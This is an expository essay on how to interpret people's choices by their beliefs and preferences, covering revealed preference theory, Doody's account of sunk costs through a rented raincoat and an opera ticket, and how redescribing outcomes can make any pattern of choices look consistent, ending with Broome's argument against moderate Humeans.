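# What counts as a reasonable interpretation of someone's choices

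## What is it to say that someone prefers one thing to another?

To interpret a choice is to explain it by what the person who made it believed and preferred. People do this all the time, as when an onlooker sees a woman cross the road and supposes that she wants bread and believes the bakery opposite is open. Philosophers say that the onlooker has *rationalised* her choice, meaning that he has found beliefs and preferences that make sense of it (the word doesn't imply making excuses here). His claim that she has those beliefs and preferences is an *attribution*. The subject belongs to the philosophy of action and to decision theory, the formal study of how beliefs, preferences and choices fit together, and economists and psychologists have also worked on it.

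A claim about what someone prefers can fit the facts and still be absurd. The onlooker might have supposed that the woman prefers pavements with an even number of paving stones, and that she had just counted them. This explains the crossing as well as the bakery does, but nobody would believe it. Explaining what is wrong with it is surprisingly hard, and a good place to start is with what it means to say that someone prefers one thing to another.

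### Preferring, wanting, enjoying

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines preferring one option to another as taking the first to be more desirable or more worth choosing. So a preference always involves two options, while a desire can be for just one thing. Someone can want a dog and also want a cat, and neither desire settles which animal she would take if she could have only one.

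Preference is also different from enjoyment and from self-interest, although economists and their critics often treat the three as the same. The philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman separates them in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter on what economists mean by "preference". Parents choosing shoes for a seven-year-old act on a preference when they pick the pair they think is best for the child, and they may have no idea how the decision affects their own interests. A driver who shoots another driver in a rage also acts on a preference, but wants to do harm and expects no benefit.

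Economists use the word "prefer" differently from most people, which can cause confusion. Suppose Bonnie would have liked to go out with her friends but stays at home because she promised to babysit. Most people would say that she preferred to go out but kept her promise, whereas economists would say that she preferred to stay at home, because they count the promise among the things that shape her preference. Hausman calls a preference in this sense a *total* comparative evaluation, one that takes in everything the agent considers relevant. Formal theories of choice need this sense because preferences would otherwise leave out some of what moves people to act.

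### Rankings and the numbers that stand for them

Those theories begin with two requirements. *Completeness* means that for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Transitivity* means that if she finds cherries at least as good as blueberries, and blueberries at least as good as strawberries, then she finds cherries at least as good as strawberries.

Completeness is the easier one to doubt. Many philosophers see nothing irrational in having no view on whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more people live to sixty.

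The usual defence of transitivity is the *money pump*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* entry describes a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for any swap she likes. She starts with A, and a dealer sells her C for A and ten cents, then B for C and ten cents, then A for B and ten cents. She ends up with her original stamp and thirty cents less, and the dealer could repeat the cycle. A critic can reply that her preferences among stamps need not carry over so simply to combinations of stamps and money. Indifference raises another problem for transitivity. In a row of a thousand cups of coffee, the first has no sugar and each of the others has one grain more than the cup before it. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, yet many people would much rather have the first cup than the last. Hausman expects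 that experimenters could find some intransitivity in everybody, given a long enough series of choices, but he compares such lapses to mistakes in arithmetic, which do not discredit its rules.

If someone's preferences over a limited set of options are complete and transitive, she can write the options on lined paper, with better ones higher up and ties on the same line. Any numbering of the lines that gives higher lines higher numbers is a *utility function*. Utility in this sense is an index of position in a ranking, not pleasure or anything else that people pursue. An agent who "maximises utility" chooses, from the options she believes she has, one that she ranks no lower than any other.

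A ranking is not enough to guide a choice when the options are risky. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone choosing a holiday who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The utilities 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1. Suppose she is offered a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam instead of Bangkok. The toss has an average utility of 2 on the first set of numbers, the same as Bangkok, but 50.5 on the second, far more than Bangkok's 2. So neither she nor anyone else can work out from the ranking alone whether she should take the toss.

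The philosopher Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, got round this by using gambles to measure how far apart the options stand. Suppose she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. Set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. Then:

utility of Bangkok = (3/4 × 1) + (1/4 × 0) = 0.75

The sum on the right is the lottery's *expected utility*, which we get by multiplying each prize's utility by its probability and adding the results. The coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5, so she should go to Bangkok. The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, like the zero points of Celsius and Fahrenheit. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok has a utility of 4 and the toss has an expected utility of 3, so she should still go to Bangkok.

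Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that one can represent an agent as maximising expected utility whenever her preferences among gambles satisfy a short list of conditions. Besides completeness and transitivity, the important one is *independence*, which means that if two gambles differ in a single prize, she should prefer the gamble whose prize she prefers. Outside games of chance, the probabilities are usually the agent's own degrees of belief, so her choices depend on both her beliefs and her preferences. For example, whether someone approaches a stray dog depends on how likely she thinks it is to bite, and on how much she minds being bitten compared with how much she wants to get the dog home.

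### What choices reveal

Preferences can't be observed. The economist Paul Samuelson found this unacceptable, and in 1938 he proposed to rebuild the theory of the consumer from observable choices, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The result is *revealed preference theory*.

The central condition of revealed preference theory is the *weak axiom of revealed preference*. If someone chooses x from a menu that also offers y, she never chooses y but not x from a menu that offers both. Suppose a café offers Mimi coffee or tea, and she takes coffee. The next day it offers coffee, tea or cocoa, and she takes tea. This breaks the axiom because she chose coffee over tea, then tea over coffee, when the only change was the addition of cocoa, which she didn't take. Taking the cocoa would not have broken the axiom.

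If a person's choices from all menus of two or three options satisfy this axiom, there is a complete and transitive ranking with her choices always at the top. Say that Mimi takes coffee when the choice is coffee or tea, and tea when it is tea or cocoa. When all three are on offer, taking tea would break the axiom because coffee is there, and taking cocoa would break it because tea is there. So she takes coffee. Since she took coffee when cocoa was available, she must also take coffee when the choice is coffee or cocoa. Her ranking is therefore coffee, tea, cocoa.

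Some economists conclude that preference is just this ranking. Hausman objects that the theorem proves only that a ranking exists, not that the ranking is what anyone means by preference.

### Patterns of choice or states of mind?

On the *behavioural* reading, "Mimi prefers coffee to tea" means that she does choose coffee, or would, when she can have either. On the *mental* reading, it means that she has a state of mind that helps to cause the choice, and the choice is evidence of that state. Dietrich and List, in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (2016), treat preferences in the mental sense as real but unobservable, like electrons.

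The best argument for the mental reading concerns belief, and Hausman makes it using the example of Romeo. Romeo finds Juliet in the tomb, thinks she is dead and drinks poison. She is alive, so he could have eloped with her instead. If choice defines preference, Romeo preferred death to eloping with Juliet. But he did not prefer death. He had a false belief, and no observer who was unaware of it could infer his preference from his choice.

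Hausman adds that people have preferences about things they never get to choose. When Darcy proposes to Elizabeth in *Pride and Prejudice*, he would much rather she accepted, but that choice is hers. A game theorist who wants to predict whether he will propose has to know that preference and how likely he thinks she is to say yes. Appealing to what Darcy *would* choose if it were up to him defeats the purpose of defining preference by choice, because hypothetical choices are no easier to observe than preferences. They also depend on belief. If King Charles had one button that kept the United States in NATO and another that took it out, nobody could predict which he would press without knowing what he thought the buttons did.

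The philosopher Johanna Thoma defends the behavioural reading in *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020). She grants the point about belief by accepting a "limited mentalism": the theorist must describe the options in a way that fits the agent's beliefs, but can then treat preference as choice among the options so described. On this approach, Romeo, who believed Juliet was dead, chose between dying and living without her, and his choice shows that he preferred to die.

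Thoma (2021) argues for the behavioural reading of preference in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*. She imagines a flatmate who sees her drink coffee one morning and tea the next, with both in the cupboard each time. She is not indifferent, since on either day she would have put up with some small inconvenience to get the drink she had. The flatmate can easily explain that she likes the taste of coffee better but had an important meeting on the second day and wanted to keep her nerves down. But a formal model needs a consistent ranking, and to get one it has to rank options as specific as coffee-on-a-morning-with-no-meeting-when-the-milk-is-not-running-out. Thoma doubts that people have attitudes towards such specific options. When she is half awake, she thinks only about coffee. She concludes that the mental reading credits people with states of mind they mostly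 do not have, whereas the behavioural reading needs only their choices to be consistent. The behavioural reading can also cover creatures whose psychology is obscure, including the rats and pigeons to which researchers have applied decision theory.

She also argues that the finely specified preferences wouldn't explain much even if people had them. If you ask a child why she swapped one picture card for another and she answers "because I preferred it", she is making fun of you. A proper answer would mention something about the card, such as that it completes a set or wins a later game.

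Hausman replies in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2024) that choices are no more finely specified than attitudes. All Thoma ever does is drink coffee one day and tea another, and even an observer with a long record of her mornings will be surprised by what she drinks when she has a sore throat. Whether preferences are choices or attitudes, the theorist describes the options as finely as the job requires and accepts that the model is an idealisation. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, objects to the limited mentalism. Thoma's rule is to include a feature in the description of an option if the agent would choose differently depending on whether she believed it was there. But she would presumably choose differently because she cares about that feature. In that case the theorist has been relying on her motives all along and has only stopped calling them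 preferences.

Beck seems right that Thoma's defence is limited, because motives do not stay out of the model. But the objection does not refute her point about explanation, which matters more for interpreting choices. Taken strictly, the behavioural reading would nearly eliminate the problem of absurd attributions, since two attributions that matched in every actual and possible choice would be the same attribution in different words. But Thoma also wants interpreters to infer ordinary desires from the pattern of choices, such as a liking for the taste of coffee. To do that, they need some way of telling a sensible inference from a silly one, and so do her opponents.

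### Formal and substantive constraints

Completeness, transitivity and independence are *formal* constraints. They limit how a person's preferences can fit together, whatever the preferences are for. A *substantive* constraint would limit what a person may sensibly prefer or care about.

Hausman illustrates the gap with Peter, who would rather have a side of mouse droppings than carrots. Under the formal theory, nothing is wrong with this preference unless it clashes with his others, as it would if he also preferred health to illness and knew what mouse droppings do to people. A harder case comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who described a man indifferent to anything that happens to him on a future Tuesday. He would accept agony on Tuesday to avoid a twinge on Monday. His preferences can be consistent, but Hausman thinks we should still call them irrational.

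Many economists avoid judging the content of people's preferences. They hold that once a disagreement comes down to taste, there is nothing left to argue about. This restraint has some merit, since a theory that makes no assumptions about what people ought to want can describe a saint and a miser with the same equations. Hausman answers that even a taste for strawberry ice cream is open to criticism, because news of an *E. coli* outbreak might put Margaret off it. This doesn't quite answer the economists, because the news changes what Margaret believes she would be eating, and a defender of purely formal constraints can accept that. A stronger objection is that economists themselves add assumptions about content when they want to make predictions, such as that people prefer more goods to fewer.

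Hausman also worries that, without some substantive principle, a theorist could make the formal constraints trivial by redescribing the options until any choices satisfied them. Even setting that aside, the constraints may not be enough for an interpreter. They would be enough if every absurd attribution clashed with something else the person believes or wants. In Peter's case a clash is quite likely, because he probably cares about his health. It is much less clear what the woman on the pavement would have to believe or want for it to clash with a fondness for even numbers of paving stones. If nothing clashes with it, is there any other reason to reject the onlooker's attribution?

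## Why does nobody wear a rented raincoat on a sunny day?

In *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy* (2020), the philosopher Ryan Doody describes a camper who rents a fairly expensive raincoat because rain is forecast for her trip. When she gets to the campsite, the sky is clear. She could still wear the coat because she has paid for it, but it wouldn't keep her any drier and she would feel silly walking around in it.

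Doody calls wearing the coat "totally nuts", which seems right. Yet an onlooker who saw the camper wearing it could make sense of her choice by supposing that she loves wearing raincoats in the sun. That could be consistent with everything else she believes and wants, so it must be unbelievable for some other reason. Doody reaches his answer by comparing the camper with people who do feel that they should use something because they paid for it.

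### Tickets, premiums and other sunk costs

A *sunk cost* is money, time or effort that has already been spent and cannot be recovered, such as the camper's rental fee. Economics textbooks teach students to ignore sunk costs, because a decision can only affect the future, and call it a fallacy to do otherwise. Doody prefers the philosopher Robert Nozick's neutral phrase, *honouring a sunk cost*, which means continuing with something one would have dropped if not for the sunk cost.

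His main example is a man who pays $100 for a ticket to *La Traviata* two weeks in advance. On the night, he thinks the opera would be nice but staying at home would be nicer. If he had found the ticket in the street, he would stay at home without hesitation. But because he bought it, he feels some pressure to go, and if he gives in, he honours a sunk cost.

The comparison has to keep everything the same except the earlier payment. Suppose another man is looking forward to the opera and has a ticket he bought for $100. If he hadn't bought it, he would have had to pay $1,000 at the door, which is more than he would spend, so he wouldn't have gone. He still isn't honouring a sunk cost when he goes, because he would also go if someone had given him the ticket.

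Honouring sunk costs is common. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked students to imagine that they had bought a $100 ticket for a ski trip to Michigan, and then a $50 ticket for a trip to Wisconsin that they expected to enjoy more. They then learn that both trips are on the same weekend and that they can't sell or return either ticket. Of the 61 students, 33 chose Michigan. Arkes and Blumer also had a university theatre sell season tickets at a randomly assigned price of $15 (the full price), $13 or $8. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 in the $13 group and 3.29 in the $8 group. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly.

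But losing money on something isn't enough to create the pressure. Nobody who has paid for fire insurance feels that he ought to burn his house down to get use out of the premiums. Doody also imagines a man who goes to the opera's ticket booth just to change a $1,000 bill. The tickets look like $100 bills, and an absent-minded clerk gives him nine bills and one non-refundable ticket. Two weeks later he doesn't feel like going. He has lost $100 to the opera, just as the other man has, but he can stay home with no qualms.

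Perhaps the man who bought his ticket on purpose also planned to go, and people feel that they should stick to their plans. Doody tests this idea with two versions of the purchase. In the *binding* version, the buyer finds opera tedious but wants to be someone who appreciates it, so he buys the ticket to make himself go whether he feels like it or not. In the *betting* version, he buys it only to have the option, and plans to go if he is in the mood and stay at home if he isn't. Doody thinks that he would feel pressure to go even if he weren't in the mood.

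Doody admits that some readers may not share that intuition. He needs only some betting cases in which people feel the pressure, and he suggests the Concorde airliner as one. Britain and France presumably wanted a supersonic jet only if it would make money, so they can't have carried on because they had resolved to build it at any price.

### What the coat would have to be worth

Doody's explanation relies on what he calls *diachronic misfortune* ("diachronic" means "over time"). A person suffers it when a series of choices leaves her worse off, by her own standards, than other choices would have. The man who stays at home with an unused opera ticket suffers it, because he could have been at home with $100 more. So does the stamp collector in the money pump, who pays thirty cents to get her own stamp back.

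Diachronic misfortune need not involve a mistake, since anyone who takes a sensible bet and loses suffers it. Doody (2019) points out in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* that this makes it broader than what the philosopher Brian Hedden calls "diachronic tragedy", in which people's attitudes lead them to act over time to their own *predictable* disadvantage.

Some invented numbers make the camper's position clearer. Suppose that the coat costs 30 to rent, that getting wet would be as bad for her as losing 100, and that the chance of rain is 0.7. Then:

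expected cost of not renting = 0.7 × 100 = 70

cost of renting = 30

She is right to rent the coat, and would be right at any chance of rain above 0.3. But it stays dry, so she loses 30, when without the coat she would have lost nothing. Her loss is a diachronic misfortune, although she did nothing irrational.

Now let *w* be the value to her of wearing the coat in the sun, compared with leaving it in her bag. On a dry day the possible outcomes are:

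never rented the coat = 0

rented it, left it in the bag = −30

rented it, wore it = *w* − 30

If she is like most people, *w* is a little below zero because she would feel silly wearing the coat. If it is −5, wearing the coat leaves her at −35. Wearing it is better than leaving it in the bag whenever *w* is above 0. The rental cost of 30 doesn't affect this comparison because it is the same either way, which is the textbook argument for ignoring sunk costs. But wearing the coat is as good as never having rented it only if *w* is at least 30.

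To explain why a camper is wearing a raincoat on a sunny day, an onlooker only has to assume that she likes wearing it a little. He needs a stronger assumption to believe that the whole trip has gone her way, namely that wearing the coat in the sun is worth at least 30 to her.

No formal condition rules out a *w* of 30, or of 300. Her preferences could be complete and transitive, and she would have maximised expected utility both when she rented the coat and when she put it on. She couldn't lose by renting a raincoat, whatever the weather. She could still have had some reason to look at the forecast first, though it might seem odd.

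The same sums work for the opera ticket. Let *v* be the value of an evening at the opera compared with an evening at home. In the betting version, suppose that the buyer expects to be in the mood with a probability of 0.8, that *v* would then be 150, and that he would otherwise stay at home. The expected value of buying the ticket is:

0.8 × (150 − 100) + 0.2 × (−100) = 40 − 20 = 20

Not buying it is worth 0, so he should buy it. On the night, he isn't in the mood, so *v* is −10. Staying at home leaves him at −100, and going leaves him at −110. People would think nothing had gone wrong for him only if they believed *v* was at least 100.

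Others would easily believe that the opera-goer values the evening that much, because the people seated around him paid about the same amount and presumably most of them thought it would be worth it. The price of renting a raincoat isn't similar evidence for the camper, because people pay it to stay dry. The opera-goer's value is more than three times the camper's, so the size of the number can't be what makes hers absurd.

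### Hiding a loss

Doody proposes that people want to be able to tell a plausible story about themselves in which they have not suffered diachronic misfortune. They feel pressure to honour a sunk cost when giving up would make the misfortune obvious and carrying on would let them still tell that story.

If the opera-goer stays at home, his loss is obvious. The only relevant difference between him and someone who never bought a ticket is that he has $100 less, and everyone would rather have the $100. If he goes, he looks exactly like a man who wanted to see *La Traviata* and is now seeing it. Going hides a change of heart in the binding version, where he no longer wants what he wanted for himself two weeks ago, and a bad guess about his own mood in the betting version.

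The camper can't hide anything. Her loss is obvious if she leaves the coat in her bag, and if she wears it she draws attention to the fact that she rented a raincoat and it didn't rain. Burning down an insured house would be no better, since nobody would believe that the owner had hoped for a fire all along. (Insurance fraud would be a believable motive, but hardly a flattering one.)

The man with the accidental ticket is a harder case for Doody. Strictly speaking, he has suffered diachronic misfortune too, because he could have changed his $1,000 at a bank and kept all of it. Doody accepts this and says that the case then depends on what other people know. If everyone knows that the man only wanted change, going to the opera hides nothing. If he could convince others and himself that he had wanted a ticket, he might feel some pressure to go. This seems right, but it means that how he got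 the ticket matters only because it affects what people can believe about him.

Doody's proposal about what people want is a psychological hypothesis, and the evidence for it is mixed, though *Social and Reputational Drivers of Sunk-Cost Sensitivity in Individual and Collective Decision-Making* (Mattei, 2025) reports that persistence fades without a social audience or obligation. It is a separate question whether such a wish would make it rational to honour sunk costs. We can use Doody's account of what makes a story plausible without settling either question, and that account applies to anyone who interprets a choice.

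### Public weather and private moods

Doody holds that a plausible story must be coherent internally and externally. Internal coherence means that the beliefs and preferences in the story fit together, and the formal constraints belong to this part. External coherence means that the story fits with what its audience knows and expects. In particular, it must attribute attitudes that the audience considers "relatively natural to care about". The audience may be other people or the person whose story it is.

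Some facts are public, so people can't pretend they are different. Everyone at the campsite can see the sun, so the camper can't pretend that she is wearing the coat because of the rain. Other facts are private, such as the mood of the man in the next seat at the opera, which nobody else there knows.

Doody uses two imaginary game shows to show what difference this makes. In one, a contestant knows that box A contains a skiing holiday and box B a beach holiday. She slightly prefers the beach, so she puts a $50 voucher in box B. She may then take either box, but she starts thinking about the ski slopes, changes her mind and takes box A, leaving the voucher behind.

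The other show offers a cruise and a stay on a ranch. Everyone knows that the host rolled a die to decide where the prizes went, and that the ranch has a five-in-six chance of being in box B. The contestant prefers the ranch, so she puts her voucher in box B. Then she learns that the ranch is in box A. She takes box A and loses the voucher.

Both women could have had the same holiday and $50 as well. Doody thinks that most people will find the skier foolish and the woman who wanted the ranch merely unlucky, and he explains this by what each could have hidden. The skier could have taken box B, and nobody would have known that her tastes had changed. The other woman couldn't have hidden that she didn't get what she wanted. The audience knew the odds, so they could tell from where she put the voucher that she wanted the ranch, and they could see that the ranch wasn't there.

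However, privacy can't be the whole explanation, because the camper's tastes are as private as anyone's, and nobody can check that she doesn't love raincoats. In another of Doody's examples, a man rents a suit for a friend's cocktail party because he expects to meet his idol there, then learns that she isn't coming. If he hadn't rented the suit, he would slightly prefer to dress more casually. He can still wear it without anyone suspecting that he has lost out, because he might well have wanted to wear a suit all along.

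The suit and the raincoat are both rented, and in both cases everyone can see that the reason for renting has gone. If the suit also cost 30, the man would need people to believe that wearing it was worth at least 30 to him, just as the camper would with her coat. The formal theory doesn't distinguish between them. The difference is that people readily believe someone might like wearing a suit to a party, but not a raincoat in the sun.

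Part of the reason is that people know *social scripts*, sequences of behaviour that they have seen many times and expect of one another. Buying a ticket in advance and then going to the opera is one script, and dressing up for a party is another. When someone follows a script, others assume he has the usual motive, so he doesn't have to explain himself. Renting a raincoat is also part of a script, but in that script people put the coat on when it rains.

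A story can be plausible in Doody's sense without being the most likely one. Howard, Sehl and colleagues (2024), in *Sunk cost predictions as theory of mind*, told people about a character called Pax who had collected two identical-looking rocks, one easy to get and one hard to get, and could keep only one. When Pax was described as a human adult, people expected Pax to keep the rock that had been hard to get. So people know that others hold on to things they have put effort or money into, and a woman at the opera might guess that the man beside her came only because he had paid. He still has deniability, which is all Doody's hypothesis requires. But if she wants to know why he really came, plausibility isn't enough, because both explanations are plausible.

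### Raincoat enthusiasts and blizzards

If plausibility depends on the audience, changing only the audience should change it. Doody imagines that the camper's companions all belong to the Society for Raincoat Appreciation, whose members enjoy discussing raincoats and wearing them in all weather. They might well believe the camper had wanted to wear the coat whether or not it rained. Doody thinks she might then feel some pressure to put it on, provided she could also convince herself of this.

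This is a good test because the rental fee, the weather and the available choices are the same as before. But the society could make the story more believable in two ways. First, the camper's presence among its members is evidence about her, since people who go on holiday with raincoat enthusiasts are more likely than most to be enthusiasts themselves. Even an interpreter who finds the hobby ridiculous could use that evidence. Second, the members might find a love of raincoats so natural that they would assume a stranger shared it. If the camper had pitched her tent next to theirs by accident, they might believe the story while everyone else on the campsite laughed at it, and we can't tell from Doody's standard whom to trust.

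Doody's other test keeps the audience the same and changes the weather. Suppose the opera-goer bought his ticket meaning to go unless it snowed heavily, and it does snow heavily. He can't hide the snow, but he can still let people think he likes opera enough to put up with it. If *s* is the cost to him of travelling through the storm, they would have to believe that he values the opera at 100 + *s* or more. This is easy to believe when *s* is 20, because plenty of people would go out in the snow for an opera they had been looking forward to. When *s* is 1,000, and the authorities have declared a state of emergency and only the foolhardy are leaving their homes, they would have to believe that he values one performance of *La Traviata* at 1,100. Doody thinks that by this point the story has become incredible and the pressure to go has disappeared. People stop believing the story somewhere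 between 120 and 1,100, although no formal constraint applies at any point.

He says much the same about a production that turns out to be dreadful. The ticket-holder might claim to like bad opera, to watch it ironically, or to find any opera edifying. He would run out of explanations only if the performance were literally torture.

Several well-known stories about snowstorms seem to count against Doody here. Arkes and Blumer describe a man who wins a ticket to a football game and persuades a friend to buy one and come along. When a blizzard begins, the winner wants to stay at home, but the friend insists on going because he doesn't want to waste the twelve dollars he paid. They adapted the example from the economist Richard Thaler. In Thaler's own version, which Chicago Booth has published, he and a friend had free tickets to a basketball game more than an hour's drive away and stayed at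 home because of a snowstorm. The friend remarked that they would have gone if they had paid full price.

Doody can reply that these storms weren't bad enough. Sports fans do go out in terrible weather, so someone could still believably want to see the game that much. A more serious problem is that the friend with the twelve-dollar ticket says openly why he wants to go, and a man trying to hide a loss doesn't usually announce it. This counts against Doody's claim about where the pressure comes from, at least in this case, but not against his standard of plausibility, since the friend's remark would be just as good a guide to his motives if he had no wish to hide anything.

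### Natural to care about

The standard depends heavily on the phrase "natural to care about", and Doody does not settle what it means. At different points he writes of what people "typically" care about, attitudes that seem "reasonable" to an audience, and ways of caring that people find "intelligible". All three lead to the same conclusion about the raincoat, but they can lead to different conclusions in other cases.

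If "natural" means *common*, the camper's supposed taste isn't natural, because hardly anyone has it. Doody encourages this reading when he remarks that people don't wear raincoats on sunny days. But some rare tastes are easy to believe in. Very few people spend their nights recording bat calls, yet if a neighbour went out every evening with a microphone and said he was doing this, people would believe him. Rarity is a reason to want more evidence before attributing a taste to someone, and it isn't clear why it should ever be more than that. How common a taste is also depends on how one describes it. Almost nobody likes wearing rented raincoats in the sun, but the same taste could be described as liking to wear clothes one is fond of, which almost everybody does.

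"Natural" can't mean *worthwhile* as a general rule for interpreting choices, because a plausible story can credit people with caring about things that aren't worth caring about. The driver who shoots another driver in a rage wants something terrible, and that is no reason to doubt that he wants it. Doody's word "reasonable" makes this easy to miss, since it can be reasonable to attribute an unreasonable preference to someone.

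People may not ordinarily distinguish what is common from what is worthwhile. In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe asked 92 people about twenty items, such as how many hours of television a person watches in a day. Some estimated the average amount, some the ideal and some the normal. People put the average for television at about four hours, but the normal amount at about three. For 14 of the twenty items, the normal amount fell between the average and the ideal. So people who say it isn't normal to want something may mean partly that few people want it and partly that nobody should.

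How much this matters depends on what the standard is for. Doody wants to predict when people will feel able to hide a loss, so he needs to know what audiences will believe, however muddled their reasons. But an interpreter who wants to know what the camper really prefers should not let disapproval make him reluctant to believe that she loves raincoats.

The remaining possibility is that "natural" means *understandable*. This fits the cases best. The bat enthusiast's hobby is rare, and the angry driver's goal is bad, but we can see what each of them wants. It also explains why the raincoat society helps, since its members could presumably say what they like about raincoats. But it isn't obvious what makes a want understandable, or how much a person has to explain. Suppose the camper said that she was thinking of buying the same coat and wanted to see how it felt on a long walk. Nobody would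 think her mad, although she would be wearing the same coat in the same sunshine, and wearing it might be worth exactly 30 to her.

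## Can any pattern of choices be made to look consistent?

When the camper says that she is trying out a coat before buying one, she redescribes wearing a raincoat in the sun as a test. Interpreters redescribe choices like this all the time, and they are often right to. But Hausman worried that a theorist who could redescribe options freely could make any choices satisfy the formal constraints. If he is right, transitivity and the other constraints rule out nothing until someone decides which descriptions to allow.

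### A recipe that always works

Mimi took coffee when the café offered coffee or tea, and tea when it offered coffee, tea or cocoa. This breaks the weak axiom of revealed preference, so no ranking of the three drinks puts her choice alone at the top both times. But we could describe each drink together with the menu it comes from, and give a utility of 1 to whatever she chose and 0 to everything else:

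| Option | Utility |
|---|---|
| Coffee, from a menu of coffee and tea | 1 |
| Tea, from a menu of coffee and tea | 0 |
| Coffee, from a menu of coffee, tea and cocoa | 0 |
| Tea, from a menu of coffee, tea and cocoa | 1 |
| Cocoa, from a menu of coffee, tea and cocoa | 0 |

Mimi now maximises utility on both days. The same method works for anyone. Write C(M) for the option that a person chooses from a menu M, and define the utility of taking x from M as follows:

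u(x, M) = 1 if x = C(M)

u(x, M) = 0 if x is any other option on M

When she faces menu M, she can only get pairs that include M. Only the pair she takes has a utility of 1, so she maximises u whatever she chooses. If she would be equally happy with several options on a menu, we can give each of them a utility of 1. If she takes coffee on Monday and tea on Tuesday from the same menu, we can add the day to the description.

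This ranking is complete and transitive, because any ranking by numbers is. It also satisfies the weak axiom, but only because the axiom never applies. Someone can violate the axiom only if the same two options appear on two different menus, and under these descriptions no option is on more than one menu.

Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, gives a similar recipe for preferences that run in a circle. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. We can split A into two outcomes and rank them like this, with ≻ meaning "ranks above":

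A when the alternative is B ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A when the alternative is C

The circle is gone, although she would still make all the same choices.

The stamp collector in the money pump could say that she paid thirty cents for a large improvement. She started with "stamp A when the alternative is C", which is at the bottom of this ranking, and finished with "stamp A when the alternative is B", which is at the top. If the dealer offers her C again, her stamp drops back to the bottom, and she will happily pay another thirty cents. As Filipović notes, the money pump is an objection to her preferences only if we assume that she is trading ordinary goods, which stay the same whatever the alternative is.

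### Polite guests

Banning redescription altogether would be a mistake. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, retells an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a guest chooses between two pieces of fruit and his host gets the other. If there is an orange and a big apple, he takes the big apple. If there is an orange and a small apple, he takes the orange. If the choice is between the two apples, he takes the small one to be polite. So he seems to prefer the big apple to the orange, the orange to the small apple, and the small apple to the big apple.

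There is nothing wrong with the guest's preferences. He cares about what he leaves for his host as well as what he eats, and if we include this in the descriptions, he has a perfectly good ranking:

big apple, leaving an orange ≻ orange ≻ small apple ≻ big apple, leaving a small apple

Formally, this is the same trick as before, since we have split one option according to its alternative. But this description mentions something the guest might care about, so we can check it against his other choices. For example, he will probably be polite about cake too. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) discusses Sen's version with cake, in which a guest takes the middle slice of three, but takes the smaller of the other two when the largest isn't there. We could have predicted this from his choice of fruit. We can't use the ones and zeros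 we gave Mimi to predict anything, because we can't fill them in for a new menu until she has chosen from it.

In another of Sen's examples, a woman accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea. If the acquaintance had offered her a choice of tea or cocaine, she would have stayed at home. It is easy to understand why adding cocaine to the menu would change her mind about tea, since she would learn from the offer that she would be having tea in a house where people take cocaine.

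Baccelli and Mongin are dissatisfied even with redescriptions as natural as these. Sen's examples are meant to challenge *contraction*, the condition that someone who chooses an option from a menu should still choose it when some of the other options are removed. If we describe each slice of cake together with what it leaves for other people, the guest no longer breaks this condition, but only because his second menu is no longer part of his first, so the condition doesn't apply. Baccelli and Mongin would rather have a version of the condition that, together with his politeness, *implies* his choice. This is reasonable to ask of someone defending the condition. It matters less to an interpreter who wants to know why the guest took a small slice, because politeness explains that anyway.

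### Maurice and Herb

The philosopher John Broome devised a case that is less straightforward. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks that staying at home would be cowardly. (Going to Rome instead wouldn't be cowardly, since he thinks of it as a cultured thing to do.) His preferences therefore seem to run in a circle:

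home ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home

If we split staying at home into two outcomes, he has a consistent ranking:

home instead of Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home instead of mountaineering

Filipović compares Maurice with Herb, an investor choosing between shares in Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen. Herb's only aim is a higher return, but how he feels about buying a share depends on the alternative. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. We can repair his preferences in the same way as Maurice's, by distinguishing Fiat-instead-of-Renault from Fiat-instead-of-Volkswagen. Most people would accept the repair for Maurice but not for Herb.

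### Broome's argument

Broome uses Maurice to argue against a view named after David Hume, who held that someone could prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger without going against reason. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome defines a Humean as someone who believes that no preference can be irrational. Extreme Humeans add no further constraints, while moderate Humeans think some combinations of preferences are irrational, such as intransitive preferences, or preferring the worse means to an end when one doesn't care about the means for their own sake. Anyone who accepts formal constraints and rejects substantive ones holds roughly the moderate position.

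Mamou sets out Broome's argument in seven steps, which are roughly these:

1. Rational preferences are transitive.
2. Maurice's preferences are rational, although they seem to run in a circle.
3. His preferences are transitive after all if staying at home instead of going to Rome and staying at home instead of going mountaineering are different outcomes.
4. But if people can split outcomes however they like, any preferences can count as transitive, and the requirement is empty.
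5. So there must be a limit. Either some differences don't create separate outcomes, or rational people have to be indifferent to them.
6. Moderate Humeans can't accept either limit, because both imply that some preferences are irrational in themselves.
7. So moderate Humeans must become extreme Humeans or stop being Humeans.

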